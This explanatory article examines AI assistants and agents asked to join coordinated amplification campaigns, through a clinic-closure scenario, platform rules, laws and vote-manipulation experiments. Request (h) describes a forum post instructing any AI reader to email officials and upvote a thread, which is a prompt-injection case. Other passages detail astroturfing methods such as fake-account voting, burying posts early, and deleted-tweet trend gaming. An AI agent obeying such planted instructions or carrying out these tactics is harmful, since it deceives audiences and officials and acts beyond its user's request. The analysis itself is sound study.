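# How AI Assistants Should Respond to Requests to Join Coordinated Amplification Campaigns

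## What is a coordinated amplification campaign, and how is an AI assistant asked to join one?

A coordinated amplification campaign is an organised effort by several people or accounts to make a message more visible or to make its support look larger. Trade unions, charities, fan clubs, companies and governments all run them, with methods ranging from letter-writing evenings to networks of fake personas on social media. A campaign can show officials how many people already care about a question, fake support that doesn't exist, or do both.

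An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that uses a large language model to answer requests in ordinary language. Someone who wants a cause to look bigger can ask an assistant to write many versions of one message. An assistant that can also act through tools, for example by posting, voting or sending email, is an agent, and the same person can ask it to publish those versions.

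### Coordinated, automated, inauthentic

People who argue about these campaigns often treat three different properties as one. A campaign is coordinated when several people or accounts act on a shared plan. It is automated when software does the posting, voting or sending. It is inauthentic when it misleads people about who is speaking, how many are speaking, or on whose behalf. A reader who sees two hundred similar comments within an hour cannot tell from the comments alone whether two hundred people agreed to write them or one person ran a script.

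Each property can occur without the other two. A union that asks 300 members to ring their representative on Monday morning has coordinated them, but every caller dials by hand and gives a real name. A harbour office might use a script to post daily tide times from an account whose profile says it is automated, without coordinating a group or misleading anyone. A restaurant owner who types one glowing review of her own restaurant under an invented customer's name has worked alone and by hand, but the review is inauthentic even if everything it says about the food is true.

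The properties can also occur in different combinations. Supporters of a hospice could each authorise an app to post the same appeal from their accounts at noon, with a line explaining the arrangement. That campaign is coordinated and automated, but it uses only real names. If twenty employees of a public relations firm pose as local parents in comment threads and type everything themselves, their campaign is coordinated and inauthentic but not automated. So proof of coordination or automation does not establish whether anyone is misleading the audience.

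### Names for particular tactics

Astroturfing means making a campaign run by a few people look like spontaneous action by many. The word plays on AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, and on "grassroots" movements. A common tool is the sock puppet, an account that someone uses to pose as a different, independent person. An account is a sock puppet only if it involves this pretence, so a club secretary who openly runs both her own account and the club's page isn't using one.

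Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for sophisticated networks in which false identities are central and the operators try to avoid detection or seem authentic. Meta's *Security threats* page adds that these networks aim to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal. The restaurant owner's one fake review is far from meeting this definition.

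Artificial engagement means likes, votes, follows, views or comments that do not reflect the free choice of separate people. Examples include a thousand purchased followers and ten likes from one person with ten accounts.

Two other tactics, brigading and mass reporting, are aimed at a specific target. In brigading, a group descends on a person, post or community to harass, outvote or drown it out. Meta defines brigading more narrowly, as coordinated harassment meant to intimidate and silence people, which leaves out the outvoting seen on forums that rank posts by votes. In mass reporting, many users file abuse reports together to get an account or post wrongly removed. Both tactics often use real accounts under real names, so a campaign can be entirely authentic in the sense above and still seriously harm its target.

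In a template campaign, real supporters each send an organiser's draft message, with or without changes. Familiar versions include postcards with printed text and web forms with a ready-made letter. An official who receives the messages can count the supporters accurately but learns little about what each would have written alone.

### From drafting to posting

When an assistant only returns text, the user reads the draft and decides whether to send it, where, and under what name. An agent can take over these steps. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, gives the example of email, where an agent can in theory receive a message, work out what the user would want to say, and send the answer on its own instead of only helping with the wording.

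Ordinary ChatGPT subscribers can now buy agents that act through their accounts. OpenAI launched these agents, called Dots, in September 2026, and on 2 December extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 one. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts and services the user opens to it (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). According to Ortiz, *Dots opens up* (2026), Dots can also sign in to websites with passwords stored in the user's password manager, and a new activity view lets the user see, stop or redirect their background work. OpenAI said in its Japanese launch post, *dots のご紹介* (2026), that a Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

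OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users give their Dots goals and define what the agents may do without asking, with a separate check before they act. The everyday uses that OpenAI advertises are mostly domestic, such as dealing with a rising internet bill or searching for a flat, but one comes close to campaigning. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event that the user is organising and helps to rearrange the shifts.

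Meta's rival product, Muse, went on sale in the United States the same September, with a free tier. It sends email, opens a browser, fills in forms, and keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes several controls on it. Users choose whether Muse may only read their mail or also send it for them. Muse checks with them before it sends an email, and it keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do. A second program, the Sentinel, runs on the same machine and has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet.

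The version of Muse for small businesses comes closest to public posting. It connects to Facebook Pages and professional Instagram accounts. *Meta Muse for Small Business Automates Operations* (Foroudian, 2026) reports that owners keep approval over whatever it publishes, sends or spends. It can also draft advertising campaigns, analyse social media statistics and manage content production, according to *Meta puts popular new tool in hands of small businesses* (Revell, 2026).

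None of these announcements advertises upvoting a thread or reporting a neighbour. In principle, though, an agent using a browser that is signed in to a forum can click a vote button the same way it completes a booking form. Whether it does depends on its developer's rules, its owner's settings and the website's defences.

### The clinic and the eight requests

Suppose a regional health board plans to close a small clinic and is taking letters from the public before it votes. A residents' group that wants to keep the clinic open has a secretary, a mailing list and about eighty members, fifty of whom have told the secretary they are willing to write. On the town's online forum, where votes decide which posts appear first, a local blogger argues that the clinic costs too much to keep. The secretary uses an AI assistant, which in some of the requests below can also act through her accounts.

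- (a) Draft one letter. The secretary wants to write to the board in her own name and asks for a first version.
- (b) Write a template for members. She will put it on the mailing list, and members can send it as it stands or change it.
- (c) Write fifty versions for fifty named members, who will each approve and send their own. She supplies the names and, for some members, a line about how they use the clinic.
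- (d) Post repeatedly from the user's own account. She wants the appeal on the forum and under the local newspaper's stories several times a day until the vote.
- (e) Write and post fifty versions through accounts the user controls. Here no members are involved; the secretary has fifty logins.
- (f) Add votes, likes and replies to friendly posts, so that they rise up the page.
- (g) Flood the blogger's page with comments, or report the blogger to the forum's moderators.
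- (h) Join because a post or another agent, and not the user, called for it. The secretary has asked only for a summary of the week's discussion. One of the posts contains an instruction for any AI assistant reading it to email the board and upvote the thread, or a neighbour's agent sends the same appeal directly.

In requests (a) to (c), the assistant writes text and people send it. To carry out requests (d) to (g) itself, the assistant would have to be working as an agent. In request (h), the secretary asked the assistant to read, and the call to act came from another source.

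Some of the requests are ambiguous. "Add likes to friendly posts" could mean one like per post from the secretary's own account or fifty from accounts she opened for the purpose, and only the second fits the definition of artificial engagement. A request to report the blogger could concern one comment that breaks the forum's rules, or it could be for one of fifty reports that the group has agreed to file on the same evening.

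### Same words, different senders

Requests (c) and (e) are the hardest pair to tell apart, because the texts the assistant writes may be identical. Suppose the secretary asks for fifty different letters to the health board opposing the closure, each in the voice of a different resident. Letter 17 comes from a father whose son has asthma and who cannot drive to the next town. In request (c), the father is a member of the group. He reads the letter, corrects his son's age, cuts a sentence he dislikes and sends it. In request (e), the father does not exist, and the letter is sent from an account that the secretary set up last week.

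Fifty members with different reasons for needing the clinic would want letters that differ, but so would an operator with fifty logins, because identical letters would expose the operation.

The cases differ in whether a real person reads each letter, agrees with it and sends it, which mostly happens after the writing is done. An assistant without tools sees only the conversation, so it can ask who will send the letters but can't check the answer. A list of fifty invented names looks much like a list of fifty real ones, and many honest users won't think to mention the members.

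An agent that sends the letters itself may see more, including whether they go to fifty inboxes for approval or straight out through fifty logins. The approval steps in current products are of limited help here. Meta says Muse checks with "the person" before it sends an email, but that person is Muse's own user. The secretary's approval confirms that she wants letter 17 sent, not whether the father has read it. She can also keep the agent from seeing how the letters are sent by taking the text and posting it herself.

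An assistant can also miss a campaign when the requests are spread across separate chats. Fifty members might each ask their own assistant for one letter, as in request (a), and none of the assistants would have any sign of a campaign. A single operator could get the same result by asking for one letter in each of fifty separate chats.

Developers have to write rules for AI assistants that often can't tell whether a request for fifty letters comes from the secretary of a group with fifty willing members or from one person with fifty accounts. An assistant that always writes the letters will sometimes help one person pose as fifty. Refusing every such request would turn away the secretary, which is an example of over-refusal, or declining a request the assistant should have helped with. Developers set rules for what customers may do with their models in a usage policy, and they describe how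 the model itself should behave in a published model specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution.

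## What do platforms and the law forbid?

Platform rules would restrict the clinic secretary long before any law did. Meta, X, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube all forbid some ways of making support look larger, and they can hide posts or close accounts without going to court. The town forum in the example would have its own rules, but the big platforms' detailed published rules give the clearest picture of what a campaigner, or an agent acting for one, may do online. The law covers much less. The US rule on fake reviews, California's bot law and the EU's AI Act deal mainly with shopping, elections and the labelling of AI output.

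### Meta's standard and its missing word

Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* standard forbids using inauthentic accounts, Pages or Groups to deceive Meta or its users about the identity or origin of an audience, or of whoever the account claims to represent. It forbids using them to evade Meta's other rules, or to harass or silence someone by abusing the reporting system. Claiming to run such accounts also breaks the standard.

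Meta describes inauthentic behavior as deception by a network that the same person or people control. Control is what distinguishes request (c) from request (e). The secretary does not control fifty members who use their own accounts, however closely she coordinates them, but she does control her fifty logins.

Meta used to define coordinated inauthentic behavior, the severe form that relies on false identities, more narrowly. According to the change log published with the standard, an earlier version also required the operators to use a variety of techniques towards strategic objectives and to aim mainly at manipulating public debate. Meta has dropped both conditions and now refers to false identities instead of inauthentic accounts. Its *Security threats* page, last updated in December 2022, still has the older wording about public debate. Under the current standard, a sophisticated network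 that promotes a diet pill could qualify, as could one that promotes a political candidate.

Meta states that it enforces these rules "agnostic of content or ideology", so they apply even if the clinic deserves to stay open and everything in the fifty letters is true. When Meta removes a network, it may leave alone real people and communities whom the operators drew in without their knowledge.

The change log also shows that earlier versions banned deception about "the popularity of content", and that one had a separate entry for inauthentic engagement, meaning a connected network that delivers large amounts of fake engagement designed to look real. The current text has neither. Yet Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) had listed fake engagement as a type of inauthentic behavior that relied more on artificial amplification than on fake accounts.

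Meta's *Spam* standard now covers most of this. It bans buying, selling or exchanging likes, shares, views and follows, including through prize draws for people who like a page. It also bans posting or engaging at very high frequencies, whether by hand or automatically. Meta may also restrict accounts that post less often if their content is repetitive or they show other signs of inauthenticity. Under a separate guideline, Meta reduces the reach of posts when several seemingly unrelated accounts push the same content at high rates. Latin Times reports that Facebook also makes comments less visible if it flags them as coordinated fake engagement. Meta's *Inauthentic behaviour* rule for ads still uses the older wording, which forbids advertisers from deceiving people about the popularity of their content.

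In request (f), the spam standard would plainly cover the secretary if she bought 500 likes. But if she adds fifty likes from accounts she opened herself, nobody has bought, sold or exchanged anything. Meta could still act, since fifty invented residents misrepresent the identity of an audience, but it would be relying on general wording because it no longer has a specific ban.

### X: coordination allowed, duplication forbidden

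Of the five companies, X comes closest to distinguishing organising from faking in its written rules. X's *Authenticity* (2025) policy expressly allows people to coordinate "authentically" to support or oppose a cause, provided they break no other rule. It also lets one person run up to ten accounts for different purposes, such as a personal account and one for a hobby. That person may not use several accounts to post similar content, engage with the same posts or polls, or boost one of their own accounts. The secretary's fifty logins would break both the ten-account limit and the ban on duplication.

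X also forbids repeatedly posting identical or nearly identical text, known as copypasta, and sending bulk unsolicited replies. Request (d), in which the secretary posts her appeal several times a day under her own name, could break this rule even though she misleads nobody.

The rules are harder to apply to likes. X bans "coordinating to exchange engagement" and coordinating with others to inflate an account's numbers. A swap ("like ours and we'll like yours") is clearly banned. But if the secretary emails eighty members to say that a supportive post is up and they may want to like it, she might be coordinating authentically for a cause or inflating a metric, and X gives no example that settles the question.

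Under X's separate *Automation rules*, last updated in April 2026, software may publish informational or entertaining posts but may not like posts. Anyone who wants to run an AI reply bot needs X's written approval first, and automated replies may go only to people who have signalled that they want them. In February 2026, X also put a technical limit on automated replies sent through its programming interface, which outside software uses to post. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the limit applies to every ordinary free and paid plan but does not affect automated posts that are not replies.

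A developer who wants to act through someone else's account must describe the actions and get express consent, and logging in to an app doesn't count as consent. Under X's guide for developers, automated accounts must also carry a label, name their operator and link to an account that a person manages. The guide treats an app that posts identical content across several accounts as spam. That would rule out the hospice supporters' noon campaign from the earlier example, even though everyone in it has consented and the audience knows what is going on.

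Personal agents face a more basic obstacle, because X forbids automation that bypasses its programming interface, such as scripting the website, and warns that this may lead to permanent suspension. An agent that operates X through a browser on its user's behalf appears to fall under that ban, even if it only likes a single post its user chose. The user carries the risk, and the terms announced in X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since 9 October, make users responsible for features that act autonomously for them.

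### Reddit, TikTok and YouTube

Reddit ranks posts by votes, so its site-wide rules treat vote manipulation as cheating. Its help pages have long given as examples both fake accounts and groups formed to vote together on a post. That makes Reddit stricter than X towards real people. If eighty clinic supporters agree by email to upvote one post, they are such a group, even if each uses one account and votes once.

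Reddit also forbids its communities to interfere with each other, and it deals with most brigading under this rule. Its Moderator Code of Conduct holds the volunteers who run a community responsible for raids they encourage. The ADL, a US organisation that fights antisemitism, reports that Reddit opened proceedings under this code over interference with some Jewish communities, after a group of moderators asked the ADL for support.

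Reddit now requires automated accounts to identify themselves. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, published a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" on 25 March 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), developers can register permitted automated accounts, whose profiles have carried an "[App]" label since 31 March. Reddit may ask accounts that show signs of automated posting to prove that a human runs them, for now with a passkey or a face scan on the user's own device. Huffman expects these prompts to be rare, and accounts that fail may face restrictions, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. The check can establish that a person is present, but not whether that person also runs dozens of other accounts.

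In guidelines released in April 2024, TikTok (2024) banned the sale or marketing of services that artificially raise engagement and promised to remove the fake followers and likes. TikTok has since replaced that version, but *Fake Engagement and Deceptive Behavior Prohibition*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lists the same ban in the newer guidelines, along with a ban on accounts that mislead or manipulate the platform. TikTok treats political networks separately. In a December newsroom post, TikTok (2024) distinguished covert influence operations from spam and fake engagement on the same topics, which often come from people seeking money. One network it had disrupted that September had 42 accounts and targeted political discussion in Germany. The network coordinated through an outside messaging service, so TikTok could not have seen the coordination by looking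 only at posts on its own platform.

YouTube comes closest to defining real engagement. Under its *Fake engagement policy*, a view or like is legitimate when a human user's primary intent is to "authentically interact with the content". Automated views, likes and comments don't qualify, nor does engagement that people give purely for money. Creators may still ask viewers to like, share or comment. They are responsible for the actions of anyone they hire to promote a channel, and presumably for those of an AI agent they use. YouTube's *Spam Policy* bans high-volume repetitive comments that drive traffic or engagement, and the use of AI to mass-produce near-identical content. YouTube usually issues a warning for a first offence and can terminate a channel after three strikes within 90 days.

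The table shows how each company's rules would apply if the secretary tried requests (d) to (g) on its platform.

| Platform | (d) Repeated posts from her own account | (e) Fifty versions through her fifty accounts | (f) Added votes, likes and replies | (g) Flooding or reporting the blogger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Restricted if very frequent, or slower but repetitive | Banned: false identities | Banned if bought or traded; fake accounts fall under the general ban on deception | Banned if meant to harass, silence or wrongly remove |
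| X | Banned if nearly identical | Banned: duplicate content, more than ten accounts | Banned from several accounts or in exchange; no automated likes | Bulk replies banned; large numbers of duplicate or false reports banned |
| Reddit | Banned as spam if excessive | Banned as manipulation | Banned, including organised voting by real people | Banned as interference if it disrupts a community |
| TikTok | Spam rules | Banned: accounts that mislead | Trade in engagement banned; fake likes removed | Mainly a matter for harassment rules |
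| YouTube | Banned if high-volume and promotional | Banned on the same ground | Automated engagement banned; asking viewers for likes allowed | Repetitive promotional comments banned; otherwise harassment rules |

Request (e) breaks the rules everywhere. Whether requests (d), (f) and (g) are allowed depends on facts that an assistant might not have, such as how often the secretary has already posted that day and whether the blogger's comment actually breaks a rule.

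### When the accounts are real

Facebook's security teams began shutting down influence operations in 2017, after US intelligence agencies concluded that Russia had used social media in the 2016 presidential election. For several years, the teams' methods focused mainly on false accounts. Those methods did not fit "Stop the Steal", a movement that claimed the 2020 election had been stolen from Donald Trump and grew quickly on Facebook before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

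In April 2021, BuzzFeed News published a leaked report by an internal Facebook task force on what had gone wrong with Stop the Steal groups. It found that 67% of people who joined the groups came through invitations, and that 0.3% of inviters had sent 30% of the invitations. In the largest group, 137 people had each brought in 500 others, and 88 of them also ran other Stop the Steal groups. These were signs of organisation. But a third of the members had joined without an invitation, and 82% of inviters had invited fewer than ten people, as happens when a popular cause grows.

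Facebook's moderators had been judging posts and groups one at a time. Most posts broke no rule, and Facebook removed groups only after each had passed a threshold on its own, by which time replacements were appearing. The task force concluded that the harm came from the network as a whole. It conceded that a democratic or human rights movement might recruit just as rapidly, so it looked for fast growth combined with hate speech and incitement to violence. It wrote that Facebook had "little policy around coordinated authentic harm". Engadget's *Internal Facebook report finds the company bungled its 'Stop the Steal' response* raises the question the task force left open, which is what to do about an authentic grassroots movement that is harmful and contrary to the spirit of the rules.

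That September, Facebook told Reuters that it would extend its network-wide shutdowns to groups of real accounts that systematically broke its rules through brigading or mass reporting. The Reuters story, which Arab News (2021) published as *Facebook to target harmful coordination by real accounts using playbook against fake networks*, reported that teams inside the company had long debated such a step and that the change could affect campaign tactics across the political spectrum.

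The first cases came in December, shortly after the company had renamed itself Meta. Nathaniel Gleicher, its head of security policy, announced that it had removed a network in Italy and France for brigading. The network belonged to an anti-vaccination conspiracy movement called V_V and had flooded the posts of doctors, journalists and elected officials with comments to intimidate them. Gleicher explains in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* that its members used a mix of authentic, duplicate and fake accounts. Engadget's *Facebook details its takedown of a mass-harassment network* adds that they pasted swastikas onto the faces of prominent doctors, and that V_V published training videos on the messaging app Telegram on how to swap letters in key words to get past automatic filters. Meta removed the network for what its members did to their targets, not for the movement's opinions, and it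 did not ban all V_V content.

Gleicher announced a second removal, in Vietnam, for mass reporting. People there had used mostly authentic and duplicate accounts to file hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints against critics of the government. They also copied their targets' accounts and used the copies to report the real owners as impostors.

These two protocols cover more than the current wording of Meta's main standard, which mentions abuse of the reporting system only in connection with inauthentic accounts, but they still allow ordinary reporting. Meta defines mass reporting as an attempt to get something "incorrectly taken down", so fifty accurate reports of a comment that breaks the rules wouldn't count. The same fifty members would be less safe on X, which forbids duplicate reports in large numbers as well as false ones. X allows people to report in good faith by hand,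 but it reserves automated reporting for law enforcement and non-governmental organisations that have its prior consent. A residents' group might qualify, but its agent couldn't file reports until X had agreed.

### douek's objection

The Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020) quotes a Slate article from the same year in which the legal scholar evelyn douek argues that deciding what counts as coordinated or inauthentic involves value judgments. In her view, very little of what people post online is wholly authentic, and most of it is meant to get a better ranking. She calls coordination and authenticity "matters of degree" and expects all sorts of people to exploit the ambiguity.

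If the line is a matter of degree, a platform can act against one campaign and spare a similar one, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it was consistent. In September 2020, for example, Twitter (now X) and Facebook removed accounts connected with Turning Point Action, a conservative youth group in the United States, only after The Washington Post revealed that their posts were coordinated. A similar campaign that no reporter noticed might well have carried on. McGregor (2020), in *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?*, pointed out that political campaigns routinely enlist supporters to post for them.

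According to Columbia Journalism Review, Facebook argued in a report on influence operations that content is a poor guide to whether a campaign is deceptive, because deceptive campaigns reuse genuine posts to build an audience and real people unwittingly share memes that the operators made. The company therefore made fake accounts that mislead users a requirement of its definition, and accepted that many deceptive efforts would not meet it.

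That is a reasonable reply to the charge of vagueness, because whether an account's owner exists is a question of fact that a moderator can answer without deciding who is right about vaccines or clinics. But it covers only part of the rulebook, since "particularly sophisticated" and "central to the operation" are still matters of degree, and the brigading protocol dropped the fake-account test altogether. It also doesn't answer the charge of uneven enforcement, which only a full record of decisions could settle. François and douek describe in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* how pressure after the 2016 election led platforms to publish regular reports on the operations they remove, and sometimes the underlying data. Meta cautions, however, that its reports do not cover everything it enforces under the policy.

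More recent critics want to replace the concept. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, a set of research notes on the website of Fabio Giglietto, who studies such networks, summarises two papers from 2025. Hurcombe argues that Meta uses the term to shift responsibility onto outsiders and away from its own design choices and the partisan accounts it has verified. Thiele argues that platforms should target manipulation instead of inauthenticity. On Thiele's view, the V_V campaign belongs in the same category as a sock puppet network because both try to distort a debate, while a harmless pseudonym falls outside it.

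### What the law adds

The US rule on fake reviews is the most direct of the three laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, adopted it in August 2024, and it took effect on 21 October. It prohibits businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews and testimonials, including AI-generated ones, that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or has used the product. The rule clearly covers the restaurant owner's invented customer. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation.

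The rule also covers artificial engagement, but only in commerce. It bans selling fake followers or views that the seller knows, or should know, are fake and that buyers could use to exaggerate their influence for a commercial purpose. It also bans buying them for such a purpose. A letter to a health board is neither a review nor an advertisement, so the rule would not cover a residents' group that faked fifty such letters.

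The FTC has been less consistent about tools that write fake reviews. In 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, an AI writing service, because subscribers could use it to generate detailed customer reviews with no basis in what they had entered. The order barred Rytr from offering a review-writing feature. In December 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, set the order aside, calling it an undue burden on AI innovation. A business that posts a fake review still breaks the rule, but it is much less clear when the maker of the assistant that drafted the review would be liable.

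California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The ban applies when the purpose is to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. An operator who clearly discloses the bot does not violate the law.

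The law probably wouldn't cover a bot that argued about the clinic's closure, because the health board's decision is a vote by officials, not an election. It would cover the same bot if it argued about a ballot measure to fund the clinic. The law defines a bot as an automated account whose posts are all, or substantially all, made without a person, so the secretary's account wouldn't clearly count as one if she uses it herself and an agent only occasionally posts through it. The law also doesn't limit how many accounts one person may run by hand.

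The EU's AI Act instead regulates disclosure, whatever the purpose. Its transparency duties, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026. Developers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This duty arguably covers an agent that argues with strangers on a forum, but it binds the agent's developer, not the secretary. Developers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. This marking duty may apply later to systems that were already on the market in August 2026, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to give them until February 2027.

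Organisations that use AI also have duties. They must label deepfakes and disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty to disclose text has a wide exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act also exempts people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity, and this may well include a volunteer secretary.

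Even where the Act applies, the disclosure it requires covers whether a machine wrote a text, not how many people support what it says. The father in request (c) might send a letter labeled as AI-generated and mean every word. An operator could write fifty letters by hand under fifty invented names without owing any disclosure under Article 50. Using fake names on submissions to a public body can break other laws, such as those on fraud or impersonation, and some agencies have their own rules for public comments.

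## What do false popularity and brigading do?

If the clinic secretary ignores the town forum's rules and adds a few votes to her own post, as in request (f), they might only change the number beside the post, or they might bring it hundreds of extra readers. Researchers have tested this by casting false votes on live websites and recording what real users did next. Other researchers have studied what happens to an online community after members of another one descend on it, much as the residents' group would do to the blogger in request (g).

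The vote experiments provide firmer evidence because the researchers picked at random which posts to help. Studies of brigading rely on records of raids the researchers did not arrange, so it is harder to tell what a raid caused.

### How early votes turn into readers

On a site that ranks posts by votes, a few early votes can start a loop. An upvote moves a new post up the page, where more people see it. Some of them upvote it too, and it moves up again. Only about a tenth of users on such sites vote or post at all, according to a common rule of thumb used in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016), so a small minority decides what everyone else sees.

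The loop works only if the new readers mostly upvote. Extra exposure can also bring downvotes, which push a post back down. Glenski and Weninger expected extra exposure to raise posts on Reddit, where the great majority of votes are upvotes and users are supposed to save downvotes for spam, off-topic posts and other improper posts.

This example uses invented numbers to show how false votes compound. Two equally good posts about the clinic appear on the forum at the same moment, each with one point from its author. A post with fewer than 5 points stays on a back page, where 20 people an hour read it. At 5 points it moves to the front page, where 200 people an hour read it. On either page, one reader in twenty votes up and nobody votes down, so a post gains one point an hour on the back page and ten on the front. The secretary gives the second post four false upvotes at the start.

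| Hours since posting | Score without false votes | Score with four false votes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 25 | 22 |
| 4 | 5 | 45 | 40 |
| 6 | 25 | 65 | 40 |

After six hours, 480 people have read the first post and 1,200 have read the second, although readers liked both equally. If a moderator then deletes the four false votes, the second post still leads by 36 points, all from real people's votes.

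The example makes the secretary's effort look more effective than it usually would be, because it sets the front-page threshold exactly where four votes are enough. Most real posts never come near a front page, even with help.

False votes can also influence readers without changing a post's position. People who see that others liked something may judge it more favorably, which researchers call herding. The two largest vote experiments help separate herding from the effect of rank, because one of them took place on a site that didn't sort comments by popularity.

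### One false vote

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published that experiment in *Science* in August 2013. They worked with a Reddit-like news site that they can't name for legal reasons. Their sample was 101,281 comments posted over five months. As soon as a comment appeared, the researchers randomly gave it a false upvote, a false downvote or no vote. According to Observatório da Imprensa, they upvoted 4,049 comments and downvoted 1,942. UPI (2013) reports that the comments were viewed more than 10 million times and rated 308,515 times.

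MIT News reports that the next person to see a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it if it already had a false upvote, and that these comments ended up with scores 25% higher on average. Aral gives the site's mean score as 1.9 in *The Problem With Online Ratings* (MIT Sloan Management Review), so a typical comment gained about half a point. The gain was more noticeable at high scores, since comments with a false upvote were 30% more likely to reach a score of 10.

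The site didn't sort comments by popularity, so a false upvote couldn't move a comment up the page, and the 25% mainly measures herding. *Meta: social influence bias and the karma system*, a forum post that quotes the paper at length, points out that the bias should be worse on sites that do sort by popularity.

False downvotes attracted more downvotes, but they attracted even more upvotes from people who apparently thought the low score was unfair, and by the end the two reactions had cancelled out. Users didn't correct false upvotes in the same way. Aral attributes the difference to people being more sceptical of negative opinions than of positive ones. He and his colleagues also found that users' friends were quick to counter a bad score. Duncan Watts, who had done earlier experiments on social influence, told MIT News that the asymmetry would be easier to explain if the site's users tended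 to be positive, and asked whether the same would happen elsewhere.

False votes might also have only changed who voted. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team checked this by following the same users over time and comparing how often each group voted with how it voted. False votes of both kinds drew more voters, but the team found little sign that they drew a more positive type of person. Instead, the same groups of users cast a larger share of upvotes. Taylor concludes that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion of the comment.

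Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit, where votes do affect position. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program picked the newest post on the site every two minutes and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing. It cast the vote after a random delay of up to an hour, then recorded the score four days later. A second program did the same with new comments on posts that were gaining popularity. The researchers subtracted their own votes before comparing scores.

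Posts with a false upvote finished 11% higher than untouched posts, and posts with a false downvote finished 5% lower. False upvotes on comments made no clear difference to their average score, but false downvotes cut it by 37%.

| Experiment | After a false upvote | After a false downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Muchnik, Aral and Taylor: comments not sorted by popularity | Final score 25% higher | No lasting change |
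| Glenski and Weninger: Reddit posts | Final score 11% higher | Final score 5% lower |
| Glenski and Weninger: Reddit comments | No clear change in the average | Final score 37% lower |

The two experiments found different effects of downvotes, probably because the sites ranked comments differently. Reddit at the time showed only the top 200 comments by default. Glenski and Weninger suggest that in a long discussion, a single downvote may have pushed a new comment out of view, where sympathetic readers couldn't counter it with upvotes. On the site that Muchnik, Aral and Taylor used, a bad score didn't change a comment's position.

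Most of the benefit of false upvotes on Reddit went to posts that were going to do well anyway. At least half of all posts finished with a score of 2 or less, with or without a false upvote. But a post with one false upvote was 8% more likely than an untouched post to reach 1,000 points, and 25% more likely to reach 2,000. To the researchers' surprise, delaying the vote by an hour made little difference for posts. For comments, later votes had less effect.

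These figures are less exact than they look. A few enormous scores dominate the averages, so the result for comments depends on the test. False upvotes had no clear effect on the average comment score, but tests that compare whole distributions found a difference. The researchers also give two different totals for comments, 96,486 and 128,316. Among the 500 communities with the most posts, only 22% showed a significant effect from upvotes, perhaps because many had too few posts to reveal a small effect.

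Topic may matter too. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor found herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news. *Manipulating Visibility of Political and Apolitical Threads on Reddit via Score Boosting* (Carman, Koerber and colleagues, 2018) studied how extra votes affect the visibility of both kinds of thread.

Both large experiments used one vote per item, so they don't show what the secretary's fifty logins would achieve. Vice reported on a smaller project, funded by Radio Free Asia, in which researchers opened a set of fake Reddit accounts and voted with all of them. They easily got posts to the front page of a community for network security specialists. They had less success in the far busier world news community, but still pulled posts down there, for example from 70 points to 30. The researchers advised anyone who wants to bury a post to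 start as soon as possible after it appears, before it has many votes.

Audience size probably explains the difference. Ten false votes have a large effect among thirty real ones but very little among three thousand. A town forum's numbers are much closer to thirty, so the secretary could have more influence there with ten accounts than on a national news page.

### Buying a place among Turkey's trends

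Votes are one measure of popularity. Another was Twitter's list of "trends", the words and hashtags that people were suddenly using a lot. Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019) found in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, which they later extended with data up to 2021, that since 2015 sellers in Turkey had been filling this list with entries ordered by customers.

A seller controlled thousands of Twitter accounts, some fake and some belonging to real people whose passwords the seller had obtained. To make a customer's slogan trend, the seller had many of these accounts post one tweet each at a chosen moment, combining the slogan with random dictionary words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". The accounts deleted the tweets minutes later. Twitter updated its trends every five minutes and counted the tweets without checking whether they still existed. The tweets were usually gone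 by the time the slogan appeared on the list, so the customer could post the first tweet that curious readers would find.

To see this from the inside, the researchers signed up their own account for a "free followers" offer that they suspected of stealing passwords. Over six months, the account posted and then deleted 563 tweets promoting slogans that were about to trend. The researchers also interviewed 13 people whose accounts the sellers were using. Some didn't know about it. Others knew, but felt helpless or thought it didn't matter much because the tweets vanished quickly.

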